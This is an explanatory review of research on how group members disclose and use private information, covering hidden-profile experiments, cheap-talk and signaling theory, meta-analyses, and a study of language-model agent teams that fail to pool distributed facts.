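# Disclosure of private information in cooperative tasks: hidden profiles and cheap talk

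## What does it take for a team to use what only one member knows?

People who decide something together seldom start from the same facts. A physician, a nurse and a pharmacist each know things about a patient that the other two do not, and the right treatment may depend on combining what they know. Researchers who study disclosure in cooperative tasks ask whether team members share such facts when they talk, how accurately they share them, and whether the facts then change the decision. Social psychologists have studied this in groups whose members all want the right answer. Economists have developed a theory of what an informed party will tell an uninformed one when the two want somewhat different things. Computer scientists have recently begun to give the psychologists' tasks to teams of language-model agents, programs that exchange written messages before they decide.

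Suppose three colleagues, X, Y and Z, must choose between options A and B. Seven equally important facts bear on the choice. All three colleagues know the three facts that favour A. Of the four that favour B, everyone knows b1, but only X knows b2, only Y knows b3, and only Z knows b4. Each colleague therefore knows three facts for A and two for B, and enters the meeting preferring A, although the seven facts together favour B by four to three. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Cognitive Process Losses* (2016) uses the same layout, with the letters swapped.

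A *shared fact*, like b1, is one that every member holds before discussion begins. A *private fact*, like b2, is one that only one member holds at that point, also called "unshared" or "unique" in the experimental literature. In everyday English, to share a fact usually means to tell it. Here, "shared" and "private" refer only to who held the fact before discussion, so b1 is shared even if nobody mentions it, and b2 is still private after X announces it to the group. *Disclosure* is the act of announcing a private fact, and *pooling* is bringing the private facts together and basing the decision on all of them.

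This arrangement is called a *hidden profile*, in which each member's own facts favour the wrong option but the pooled facts favour the right one. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007), in *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, trace the name to a 1988 paper by the psychologist Garold Stasser and say the profile is "hidden" because no member can see the best option before the discussion. Experimenters compare it with a *full profile*, in which every member receives all the facts at the start. With a full profile, members X, Y and Z would each count four to three for B before anyone spoke.

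Now suppose the three do talk, each disclosing in turn. The table gives each member's count, with the facts for A first.

| Stage of the discussion | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has disclosed anything | 3–2 | 3–2 | 3–2 |
| X states b2 | 3–2 | 3–3 | 3–3 |
| Y states b3 | 3–3 | 3–3 | 3–4 |
| Z states b4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |

Disclosing a fact doesn't change the speaker's own count, so X still prefers A after making the first disclosure. After two disclosures, the *disclosure rate*, the share of private facts that their holders have stated, is two thirds. Yet only Z, who has not yet spoken, sees B ahead, and X and Y are undecided. If Z says only "I now prefer B", X and Y learn that Z has changed sides but have to guess why. Every member sees B ahead only after all three disclosures.

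Some hidden profiles can be solved without full disclosure. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with eleven equally convincing facts, seven for the better option and four for the worse. All three members know the four facts for the worse option and one of the seven for the better. Each member also holds two of the remaining six privately, so each starts with four facts for the worse option and three for the better. If every member states one private fact, everyone then has five facts for the better option against four for the worse. Half the private facts are therefore enough, as long as they come from all three members. How much a team has to disclose depends on the margins the experimenter has built into the task, so a disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing those margins.

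Private facts alone do not make a hidden profile. In another of Stasser and Titus's distributions, the pooled facts again favor the better option seven to four, but each member holds three facts for the better option and two for the worse. A vote before any discussion would therefore give the right answer. Brodbeck and colleagues call this a *manifest profile*. Members can still learn something from discussion, but they do not need it to choose correctly. Hidden profiles get so much attention because a good discussion can lead to a better choice than an immediate vote.

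Stasser and Titus state that the "best" alternative means only the one that most of the group's collective information supports. Their participants chose among imaginary candidates for student body president, a judgement for which no outside standard of correctness exists. If people given the full profile, meaning every fact, still do not choose the supposedly right option, the problem is in the task or in how they weigh the facts, and better pooling would not fix it.

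### Where pooling can fail

A private fact has to get through several steps before it affects a decision, and it can be lost at any of them.

A member who alone holds a fact may not know that the others lack it. X has a sheet of five facts, and nothing on it shows that b2 appears on no other sheet. Stasser and Titus told their participants that members might have received different information, but not which items differed. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) give the language-model agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* no such warning.

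A team member may find it as hard to recognize that a fact is relevant as to recognize that nobody else knows it. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, four agents must choose a place of refuge, and one candidate lies beyond a tunnel. One agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and another knows that a massive fire blocks the truck. Together, these facts suggest that nobody will get through, but each fact alone is just a detail about a truck, which its holder has no strong reason to mention. The simple counting in the A and B example doesn't work here, because a fact's value depends on a fact that somebody else holds.

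A member who sees that a fact matters may still not mention it. X prefers A, but b2 supports B. If the meeting opens with each person naming a favourite, X, Y and Z will discover that they agree, and they may well stop there with a disclosure rate of zero. Brodbeck and colleagues call it a *negotiation focus* when a group trades opinions to find the dominant one and neglects the facts behind them. This doesn't harm the decision when the profile is manifest, but when it is hidden, it keeps the group from correcting its mistake.

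The team also depends on the *fidelity* of what the holder says, which is how accurately a message conveys what its sender knows. Fidelity includes literal accuracy (whether the words are true) and recoverable information (how much a listener can work out from them), and a message can easily have one without the other. If X says "there is at least one point in B's favour", the statement is true, but Y and Z learn nothing from it because they already know b1. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), an introduction to the economic theory, describes the opposite case, in which a job applicant always says her ability is low when it is high and high when it is low. Her statements are false, but an employer who knows her habit learns exactly what she knows.

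Finally, the others may hear the fact and ignore it. *Uptake* is whether a disclosed fact changes what its hearers believe or decide. Y might hear b2, discount it because only X knew it beforehand, and leave the count at three to two. If all three private facts appear in the transcript and the team still chooses A, more disclosure will not help.

An observer who sees only the decision cannot distinguish these failures. A team that never mentioned b2, b3 and b4 and a team that mentioned and dismissed them both choose A. Distinguishing them requires a record of the discussion, or some measure of what each member believed before and after it. Li and colleagues emphasize this distinction, and conclude that their agents can use facts once somebody has disclosed them but fail to see that others may hold facts they lack.

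### Common goals and conflicting ones

So far nobody in the example has had anything to gain from A. Suppose instead that X's department would run the project if the team chose A. Y and Z disclose b3 and b4, but X keeps quiet about b2. X now knows of four points for B and three for A, while Y and Z know of three for each. Only X knows that B is better, and X has a reason not to say so. Y and Z cannot tell this silence from forgetfulness.

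Farrell and Rabin use variations on one hiring decision to show how much communication depends on motives. A firm, Rayco, wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. In the simplest version, Sally also wants the job that suits her. That job is worth 2 to her if her ability is high and 1 if it is low, and the other job is worth nothing. She has no reason to lie, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her.

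This changes if the demanding job is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low, perhaps because it pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor her work. She then wants Rayco to think she has high ability whether or not she does. Rayco learns nothing when she says so, because she would say it in either case.

Most of the theory is about the situation between these extremes, in which interests overlap but do not coincide. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives the example of spending on a public project. An informed official and a decision-maker both want to spend more when the project needs more, but the official always wants to spend somewhat more than the decision-maker does. The official is the *sender*, who sends a message, and the decision-maker is the *receiver*, who reads it and acts. The distance between the actions they want is the *bias*, written *b*. If the receiver's ideal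 budget is 50 and the sender's is 55, then *b* is 5. If they have a common goal, *b* is zero.

How much damage a bias does depends on whether the receiver can check what she hears. She cannot check *cheap talk*, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, describes as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can still have consequences. If Rayco acts on what Sally says, her words can get her the wrong job, and in the version where she wants the job that suits her, that risk keeps her honest.

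With *verifiable disclosure*, by contrast, a sender may stay silent but cannot misstate a fact. If X had b2 in a signed report, for example, X could withhold the report but not alter it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical work on direct communication into these two kinds. Real evidence can often be checked in only one direction. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but she cannot prove that she is no better, since the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose.

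A receiver who can check the sender's facts only has to wonder what the sender left out. Otherwise, she must also wonder whether what she hears is true. In formal terms, members of the groups that Stasser and Titus studied could not check each other's facts, because the experimenters collected the written descriptions before the discussion and everyone spoke from memory. Their statements were believable because nobody had an evident motive to make things up.

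The theory's predictions are equilibria. An *equilibrium* is a pair of rules, one for what the sender says in each situation and one for what the receiver does on hearing each message, such that neither party could do better by changing only its own rule. The definition requires only this stability, so one situation can have several equilibria, and some may be implausible.

When both want the match, there is an equilibrium in which Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her. There is also a *babbling equilibrium*, in which Rayco ignores whatever Sally says and always gives her the undemanding job, so she has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd for two parties who share a language and want the same thing. Still, a common goal makes full disclosure possible but doesn't guarantee it, even among perfectly rational people.

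### Two starting points

In economics, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the Crawford-Sobel model, in which a better-informed sender talks to a receiver whose action affects them both. The model assumes that each party pursues its own interest and reasons without error, and it shows that talk can convey more when the two parties' preferences are closer. In psychology, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of students to pick the best candidate and found that they mostly failed when the facts were divided among the members. They explain this failure by what people happen to remember and mention, and by their tendency to argue for the option they already prefer, without assuming any conflict of interest.

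For Stasser and Titus, when a member doesn't share a private fact, the whole group loses, including that member. In the Crawford-Sobel model, the sender is vague because the receiver would have reason to distrust anything more exact. Neither account is meant to describe human motives completely. Farrell and Rabin model a "ruthless economic Sally" who tells the truth only when it benefits her, but they remark in a footnote that real people seem to lie less, and question one another less, than game theory suggests they should.

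## Do groups find the answer that their pooled facts support?

Groups usually miss the answer that their pooled facts support. Stasser and Titus first showed this in 1985, when they asked 57 groups of four psychology students at Miami University to act as political caucuses and pick the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president.

Stasser and Titus wrote sixteen facts about each candidate, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated such items beforehand, so the experimenters could predict which would count as strengths or weaknesses. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C each had four strengths and four weaknesses. The remaining facts were neutral.

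In the full-profile condition, every member read all 48 facts. Members in the other two conditions read 30, of which 24 were shared and six were private. All four of A's weaknesses were shared, but his eight strengths were private, two to each member. In the *consensus* version, B's strengths were shared and his weaknesses were private, so all four members had reason to prefer B. In the *conflict* version, two members had reason to prefer B and the other two had reason to prefer C. Stasser and Titus expected a divided group to discuss the facts more thoroughly and so be more likely to discover that A was the best choice.

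The table gives the number of strengths, neutral facts and weaknesses, in that order, that a member read about each candidate.

| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8, 4, 4 | 4, 8, 4 | 4, 8, 4 |
| Consensus version | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 1 | 1, 8, 1 |
| Conflict version, two members | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 6, 0 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Conflict version, other two members | 2, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 2 | 4, 6, 0 |

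Groups need to share many private facts to reach A. Suppose a member of a consensus group scores each option by subtracting its weaknesses from its strengths. Before discussion, A scores −2 and B scores +3, whereas all the facts together give A +4 and B 0. The other three members hold nine private facts, six strengths of A and three weaknesses of B, that would each narrow the gap by one point. A scores higher than B only after the member has heard six of these nine facts.

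Everyone chose a candidate privately before the discussion and again after it. In between, the group made its decision.

| Condition | Members preferring A before | Members preferring A after | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 67% | 85% | 15 of 18 (83%) |
| Hidden profile, consensus | 25% | 20% | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Hidden profile, conflict | 21% | 17% | 2 of 17 (12%) |

In the full-profile groups, discussion moved members toward A. Each hidden-profile group collectively had the same 48 facts, but support for A fell slightly during discussion. In the consensus groups, members' support for B rose from 61% to 75%, and 15 of the 21 groups chose him. One conflict group never reached a decision.

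Stasser and Titus emphasize that 83% of full-profile groups chose A, compared with 18% of hidden-profile groups. The results in the consensus groups are at least as discouraging. Before discussion, a randomly chosen member had a 25% chance of preferring A, and after discussion the group had a 24% chance of choosing him, so letting one member decide alone would have worked about as well.

Of the 56 groups that decided, 52 chose the candidate who had the most supporters at the outset, or one of two who tied for the most. All seven hidden-profile groups that chose A had at least two members who had preferred him from the start. Conflict did not have the hoped-for benefit. Conflict groups chose A less often than consensus groups, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

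The evidence about what the groups said is indirect, because it comes from lists of what members could remember before and after the discussion. In the hidden-profile conditions, members remembered more of the winner's strengths after the discussion than before it. Their recall of his weaknesses did not rise significantly, although these were mostly private facts that members could have learned from one another. Perhaps nobody mentioned the weaknesses, or people heard them and forgot.

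### The same result across many experiments

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions, cites their main finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups with a full profile.

"Eight times less likely" could compare probabilities or odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes often compare odds. If 83% of full-profile groups solve a task, about 10% of hidden-profile groups would solve it if the figure compares probabilities, and about 38% if it compares odds. Stasser and Titus's 18% lies between the two. On either reading, the failure is large and not limited to one set of students in Ohio.

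Lu and colleagues also examined whether groups that disclose more decide better. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two of the correlations Lu and colleagues found. Decision quality correlated at r = .56 (0 is no relationship, 1 a perfect one) with *information coverage*, which is how much of their private information members bring into the discussion. It correlated at r = .25 with *discussion focus*, which is how much the discussion concentrates on private facts.

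Coverage is close to what the disclosure rate measures. A group that mentions every private fact once and then talks about shared facts for an hour has high coverage and low focus. Based on the squared correlations, coverage accounts for about 31% of the variation in decision quality and focus for about 6%. Mentioning the private facts at all seems to matter much more than how much of the conversation they take up.

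*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a similar result from a single experiment. Groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. All members received the same half of the information, and the experimenters divided the other half evenly among them. The groups discussed shared facts more than private ones, but only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

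The hidden-profile design gives strong reason to think that disclosure causes good decisions, since a group that never hears the private facts has no good reason to choose the right option. These findings do not quite prove it, however, because conscientious members may both mention more facts and weigh them better, which alone would produce a correlation between disclosure and good decisions.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) has a broader scope, covering 72 studies, 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. It uses "information sharing" in two senses. In 51 studies the term meant *uniqueness*, the discussion of facts that had been private. In the other 21 it meant *openness*, how broadly team members exchange information regardless of who held it first. A team whose members constantly update one another on progress could score high on openness without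 anyone disclosing a decisive private fact.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that information sharing was associated with better performance in every subset of studies they examined, although the strength of the relationship varied with the kind of sharing, the kind of task and the measure of performance. They had expected uniqueness to predict performance better than openness, because sharing unique information directly adds to the facts a team can use. Nicholson and colleagues interpreted the results as showing that uniqueness is very important. Jarrett's (2009) summary for the British Psychological Society also reports that groups spent most of their time on information that members already had in common.

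The studies behind this large number of groups differed widely in what they measured. One used videotapes to count the private and shared facts that people mentioned, and another asked team members whether they shared information freely. A third varied whether 33% or 66% of the facts were private before the discussion, but did not measure disclosure. Performance meant the quality of a decision in 46 cases, an objective result such as profitability in only eight, and a subjective evaluation in four. There is therefore much broader evidence that disclosure improves a group's decision than that it improves a company's results.

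#### When the failure is larger or smaller

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when the task had a demonstrably correct answer, when the discussion had some structure, and when members cooperated. They shared less when more of the information was private and when members differed more from one another, even though teams whose members know different things have the most to gain from talking.

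Adding people to a group does not seem to help. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites earlier research in which groups of up to eight talked for longer than groups of three and spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but did not necessarily cover more private facts or decide better. In the study's own groups of three to six, neither group size nor discussion length significantly affected the outcome. Nicholson and colleagues also list changes in group size and in the amount of shared information among the manipulations that improved neither the exchange of facts nor the decision.

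The amount of information may also matter. Students who read all 48 of Stasser and Titus's facts remembered fewer of the winner's weaknesses after the discussion than before it. Stasser and Titus suggest that the full profile may have overloaded the students, and that discussion reduced the load by focusing on the popular candidate's strengths. If so, a group may use only part of its information even when every member has all of it.

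Mesmer-Magnus, DeChurch and colleagues (2011) extended the earlier meta-analysis to 94 studies and 5,596 groups to compare virtual teams with face-to-face ones. Working through technology improved the disclosure of private facts but made communication less open overall.

### People who know each other, professionals and people paid to be right

Students who are strangers have had no time to learn who in their group is likely to know what. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale tested whether this matters by asking groups to identify the correct suspect in a case. Groups of strangers named the right person most often when every member had all the evidence, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when each member held several private clues.

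Gruenfeld and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the groups worked. Strangers mostly combined their individual opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information. Combining opinions works well if each opinion rests on all the evidence, but badly if it rests on a misleading part of it. Because laboratory groups are usually made up of strangers, experiments may make hidden profiles look harder than they would be for established teams.

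Professional training does not remove the preference for shared facts. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study of medical teams by Larson and colleagues (1996) as one demonstration that groups discuss shared information more readily than private information. This preference matters more in a hospital than in a mock caucus because members of a medical team actually depend on one another's knowledge. But a team that neglects private facts can still choose correctly when the profile is manifest.

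Weak motivation might also explain why groups fail. Stasser and Titus's participants were fulfilling a course requirement and had no stake in who won an imaginary election. In 2025, Li and colleagues instead paid participants for correct answers. They recruited 96 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and formed 24 groups of four. Members first chose an answer privately, then had 15 minutes to discuss the problem in a text chat. They then chose again, earning $1 for a correct answer and another $1 if everyone in the group was correct, so nobody could gain by withholding a useful fact.

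The groups worked on one of three tasks, including the evacuation problem with the blocked tunnel. The correct answer to that problem is North Hill, but members can rule out the other two options only by combining their facts. One member knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Two others know the facts about the truck and the fire that rule out the tunnel. The seven shared facts make North Hill look unattractive, since they include a mudslide on its walking trails.

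Discussion raised the share of members with a hidden profile who chose correctly from 12.5% to 38.5%. These groups did better than Stasser and Titus's, where discussion moved people slightly away from the right candidate. The studies differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show why. These participants had money at stake, typed their messages, and could solve their task by eliminating options rather than by weighing a candidate's merits. Their 38.5% is still a modest score for a choice among three options, as in the evacuation problem, where guessing would be right a third of the time.

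People who received the full profile were correct 60.4% of the time before any discussion. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between members' accuracy with only their own facts and people's accuracy with all of them. Poor pooling explains only part of the error, because about 40% of people chose wrongly even with every fact, compared with about 62% after discussing a hidden profile. Li and colleagues treated the tasks they generated automatically as fairly solvable only if language-model agents with the full profile reached at least 80% accuracy. Their human participants did not reach that level on these three tasks.

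The 60.4% figure may understate how well people can do with all the facts, because the full-profile participants had not talked to one another. In Stasser and Titus's full-profile condition, discussion raised support for the best candidate from 67% to 85%. A similar gain here would widen the gap that remains after a hidden-profile discussion.

### How far the results carry outside the laboratory

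The experiments isolate the effect of how facts are distributed among group members well. Stasser and Titus randomly assigned students to conditions and gave every group the same 48 facts in total, so the gap between 83% and 18% cannot come from some groups having more capable members or better evidence. An observer of a real committee cannot rule out those explanations, and usually cannot say which decision the committee should have made.

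The drawback of this control is that participants know only what they read on a sheet of paper a few minutes earlier. Unlike a pharmacist who warns colleagues about a drug interaction, a student who has read that a candidate supports longer visiting hours lacks years of training, and the group doesn't expect the student to know about such things. Established teams may also have learned whom to ask, which would fit the success of Gruenfeld and colleagues' acquainted groups.

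Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) object instead to the assumption that group members want to cooperate. Outside the laboratory, a person may withhold a fact on purpose, as X did when X's department stood to gain from A. The finding that groups fail even when nobody has an obvious reason to conceal anything still stands, but a remedy for forgetfulness may not help a real organization whose members are concealing facts.

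Teams vary in how much they cooperate, and Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found more information sharing in those that cooperated more. However, researchers typically measured cooperation by asking members how cooperative the team had been in sharing information. Members who had just heard many useful facts might give a high rating for that reason, so it is unclear whether cooperation increased sharing or sharing raised the ratings.

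Nobody seems to have counted how often hidden profiles occur in ordinary work. Organizations do bring together people with different knowledge, and *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a hidden-profile experiment with people who sit on boards, points out that boards whose members have different information can decide better if the members exchange and consider it. But a hidden profile arises only if the private facts also overturn the impression that the shared facts give.

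Chance alone would seldom produce this pattern. In the example of X, Y and Z, the group has seven equally important facts, four for B and three for A. If each member privately holds one of these facts, picked at random, and everyone knows the other four, all three private facts favour B in 4 of the 35 possible draws, or about 11%. These are the only draws in which all three members start out preferring A. In the other 31, at least two members already prefer B, and an immediate vote gives the right answer. If five of the seven facts favoured B, no draw would produce a hidden profile.

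Real teams do not receive their facts at random, however. News tends to reach one person first, while the older facts that made an option attractive have had time to spread. In the evacuation problem, everyone knows that East Town has offered shelter, but only one person has heard about the fire. When circumstances have just changed, hidden profiles may therefore be more common than they would be if facts were distributed at random. But someone who learns of a fire will probably tell the others before the group meets.

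To measure how often hidden profiles arise, a researcher would need to record what each member knew before a meeting and judge independently which option was best. That judgment could still be uncertain because, as Stasser and Titus note, a real group's facts may be incomplete, and the option that the pooled facts support may not be the best one once more is known.

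## Why do private facts go unsaid or unused?

A private fact may go unsaid simply because only one person can say it. If three people know a fact, the group hears it as long as any of them brings it up. If only X knows it, the group depends on X. Stasser and Titus built this idea into their model of discussion in 1985, and in 1987 they expressed it as a formula. Suppose each holder of a fact mentions it with probability p, independently of the others. The group misses the fact only if all n holders fail to mention it, so the probability that somebody does mention it is

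1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose each member independently mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3. A group of three then hears a fact known to all of them with probability 0.657, but a fact known to only one member with probability 0.3. In a group of six, the first probability rises to 0.882 and the second stays at 0.3. This gap appears even though nobody in the model is biased or has a motive to conceal anything.

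The gap between shared and private facts is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 in a group of three, the gap grows from 17 percentage points to 38, but the group also hears four times as many private facts. The gap shrinks again when members are very thorough. At p = 0.9, the probability that a fact is mentioned is 0.999 if it is shared and 0.9 if it is private.

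*Information sharing in decision-making groups* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Keys, 1994) found the expected gap between shared and private facts in groups of three choosing the best person to teach an introductory psychology course. In Larson and colleagues' dynamic version of the sampling account, private facts also surface late. Suppose three members have six shared facts and two private facts each, and each speaker picks at random from the facts she holds that nobody has raised. The first fact is shared with probability 6/8. After the group has raised four shared facts and no private ones, each member has two of each kind left, so the probability that the next fact is shared falls to 1/2. A short meeting may therefore end just as private facts begin to come out.

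### What members remember

Members can mention only the facts they remember. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, measured how much of the problem comes from memory. They reused Stasser and Titus's distributions of facts, but paid each group $1 for every positive characteristic of the candidate it chose and deducted 50 cents for every negative one. In the consensus version, the best candidate was worth $6 and the popular one $2.

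As in the original, the eight facts for the best candidate and the four against the popular one were private, while the four against the best candidate and the four for the popular one were shared. If every member remembers a fact with probability p and says everything she remembers, the group can expect to count these amounts:

- best candidate: 8p − 2[1 − (1 − p)^4] dollars
- popular candidate: 4[1 − (1 − p)^4] − 2p dollars

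The best candidate comes out ahead only if p is above 0.58. Students in the study by Lightle and colleagues wrote down an average of 33.2% of what they had read. At that rate, a group that shared everything it remembered would count about $1.05 for the $6 candidate and $2.54 for the $2 one. The students may have remembered somewhat more than they wrote down, because they lost their payment for recall if they made more than three mistakes and so had a reason to leave out facts they were unsure of. Still, only 2 of 18 groups chose correctly from memory, compared with all 12 groups whose members could bring their information sheets to the discussion.

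Forgetting explains only part of the failure. In a second experiment, Lightle and colleagues cut the number of characteristics per candidate from sixteen to seven. Students now recalled 84.9% of their facts correctly, which should have allowed 78% of the groups to find the best candidate, but only 35% did. Almost all the groups (93%) picked a candidate with the highest value on the checklist they had filled in together, so they were not choosing carelessly.

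Lightle and colleagues blame the 12.7% of facts that students remembered wrongly. When a student misremembers a fact, the others can correct her only if the fact is shared. In a hidden profile the shared facts favour the wrong option, so the corrections favour it too. This would also explain why groups spend so long on facts that everyone already knows, since members can disagree only about those.

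### Bargaining over first preferences

Some private facts reach the whole group and still make little difference. In *The Common Knowledge Effect*, Gigone and Hastie (1993) tested for the *common knowledge effect*, in which a fact influences a group's judgement more when more members knew it before the discussion. Participants in groups of three read short descriptions of students and judged them, first individually and then together.

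The effect can arise even if discussion only combines opinions. Suppose that knowing about a student's missed classes lowers a member's estimate of the student's grade by six points. If the group averages its three members' estimates, its judgement falls by six points when all three know about the absences, but by only two when one does. The fact then has a third of the influence, even though the member who knew it gave it full weight. Mentioning it would not increase its influence if the others kept their original estimates.

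*Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) cites Gigone and Hastie's work as evidence that group decisions reflect members' initial preferences more than what they tell each other. Stasser and Titus's results look similar, since nearly all of their groups chose a candidate who had the most support, or tied for the most, before anyone spoke.

But the same pattern would appear if members listened to every fact and found the new ones unconvincing. One way to tell the two explanations apart is to stop groups from bargaining. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2006 experiment whose procedure kept members from combining their preferences too early. The groups pooled their information more fully but did not make better decisions.

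### Judging facts by a first choice

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested individuals rather than groups. Each participant read partial information about job candidates and then the transcript of an invented discussion in which three people disclosed everything they knew without reaching a decision. Participants whose own facts had been misleading usually still missed the best candidate.

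Participants also rated how important and how accurate each fact was. They gave higher ratings to facts that supported their first choice, and the participants who showed this tendency more strongly were more likely to keep that choice. This *preference-consistent evaluation* can occur even when people aren't trying to defend their choice. People accept a fact without much thought if it fits what they already believe. If it doesn't fit, they examine it more closely to find out whether the fact or the belief is wrong, and so they find more weaknesses in it.

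In these experiments the participants still had to pick the facts out of a conversation. Faulmüller and colleagues therefore replaced the transcript with three plain lists, one for each member of an imagined group. Together the lists contained every fact about three applicants for a professorship, but each list alone favoured the wrong applicant.

| Procedure | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Read every fact once on a single list, then choose | 87% of 15 people |
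| Read all three members' lists together, then choose | 78% of 18 people |
| Read one list, state a preference, read the other two, choose again | 25% of 16 people |
| Each read one list, state a preference, then discuss in threes | 7% of 15 groups |

People who read the same three lists did far worse if they had to state a preference after the first list than if they read all three together. They worked alone and had every fact on paper, so omitted facts and bargaining could not have caused the difference. However, the experimenters labeled the first list "your information" for those who stated an early preference and "information of colleague X" for those who read all three together. People tend to trust their own information more than other people's, which may account for part of the difference.

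Knowing what the rest of the group thinks can strengthen the bias. Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and Rothmund found that people who believed they were in the majority evaluated private facts with more bias than people in the minority, and solved fewer hidden profiles. A round of opinions at the start of a meeting may therefore make the majority harder to convince when the private facts come up.

### The rewards of saying what others know

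When Y mentions a shared fact, X and Z can confirm it, and they learn that what they know is worth discussing. In 1999 Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman proposed that each confirmation makes both speaker and listener look competent, which leads people to keep repeating shared facts. They called this *mutual enhancement*. When X mentions a private fact, she may get no reaction, because nobody else can vouch for it.

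People may also be more likely to use a fact that others can confirm. Faulmüller and colleagues cite several studies in which people rated a fact as more accurate or relevant after learning that others held it too. They add that in Wittenbaum and colleagues' own study, the shared facts also tended to fit participants' preferences, so it is hard to tell whether people were responding to the sharing or to the fit.

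Later experiments separated the effect of a fact being shared from the effect of it agreeing with a person's preference. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2003), in *Präferenzkonsistenz und Geteiltheit von Information als Einflussfaktoren auf Informationsbewertung*, found that people favoured shared facts over private ones. Participants also favoured facts that agreed with their preference, whether or not those facts were shared, and asked for more information that agreed with it.

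Faulmüller and colleagues tested the two effects against each other. Participants again read a transcript that disclosed all the facts, and candidate A was the best. The two invented colleagues held facts favouring B, so most of the facts that people confirmed to each other favoured B. The participants' own facts favoured A, B or C, depending on the condition.

| Candidate favoured by participant's own facts | Chose A (correct) | Chose B | Chose C |
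|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| C | 23% | 19% | 58% |

People who started with B, the candidate whom the confirmed facts supported, were no more likely to keep their first choice than people who started with C. In both conditions 58% kept it, and only 19% of those who started with C moved to B. This is evidence against the idea that confirmation keeps people attached to a wrong choice. But the experimenters didn't rotate the descriptions among the candidates, so C's qualities may have been more persuasive than B's. The comparison also tests only what people believe after reading a printed transcript, whereas mutual enhancement is mainly about what people choose to say when others can nod or stay silent.

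### Withholding facts from competitors

Toma and Butera gave some participants a reason to withhold facts on purpose, which nobody had in the studies described so far. Groups of three French students investigated a road accident with four suspects. All three members received 19 of the 28 facts, and each member also received three private ones. Together, the private facts cleared the three obvious suspects and pointed to the son of one of them. Members kept their sheets during the discussion and knew which of their facts the others lacked. Half the groups were told to agree on the best answer. In the other half, each member was told to try to propose it first.

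| | Cooperation | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts as a share of all facts mentioned, Experiment 1 | 65% | 38% |
| Same, Experiment 2 | 62% | 34% |
| Statements ruling out a member's first choice, Experiment 1 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Same, Experiment 2 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which every member was right, Experiment 1 | 93% | 33% |
| Same, Experiment 2 | 85% | 22% |

Competition reduced the discussion of private facts but had no significant effect on the discussion of shared ones, which suggests that competitors chose what to hold back. In the cooperative groups, private facts made up only 32% of the available facts but well over half of those mentioned. This reverses the usual finding, but it fits the sampling and memory explanations, because these students could see which facts nobody else had and didn't have to remember them.

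Some of the difference in disclosure may also come from how long the groups talked. In Experiment 1, the discussion in competitive groups stopped as soon as one member was ready to answer, after 131 seconds on average, while cooperative groups talked for 216 seconds. Toma and Butera point out that someone in the cooperative groups also proposed an answer after about 131 seconds, so the competitors were not deciding more hastily. But the cooperative groups then had about 85 more seconds to mention private facts.

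Toma and Butera conclude that competing groups did worse because members failed to rule out each other's first choices, and that disclosure as such did not explain the difference. This conclusion is less secure than the results in the table because the measures of disclosure and of ruling out suspects overlap. In a typical statement ruling out a suspect, a member said that the culprit could not be Mrs. Y because they knew it was a man, which also disclosed a private fact. With 30 groups in one experiment and 28 in the other, a statistical model can't separate the two measures well.

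In the second experiment, mistrust statistically accounted for both the missing facts and the missing challenges. But members reported their mistrust after the discussion, and one of the three questions was whether they had hesitated to communicate information, which is close to measuring the withholding itself.

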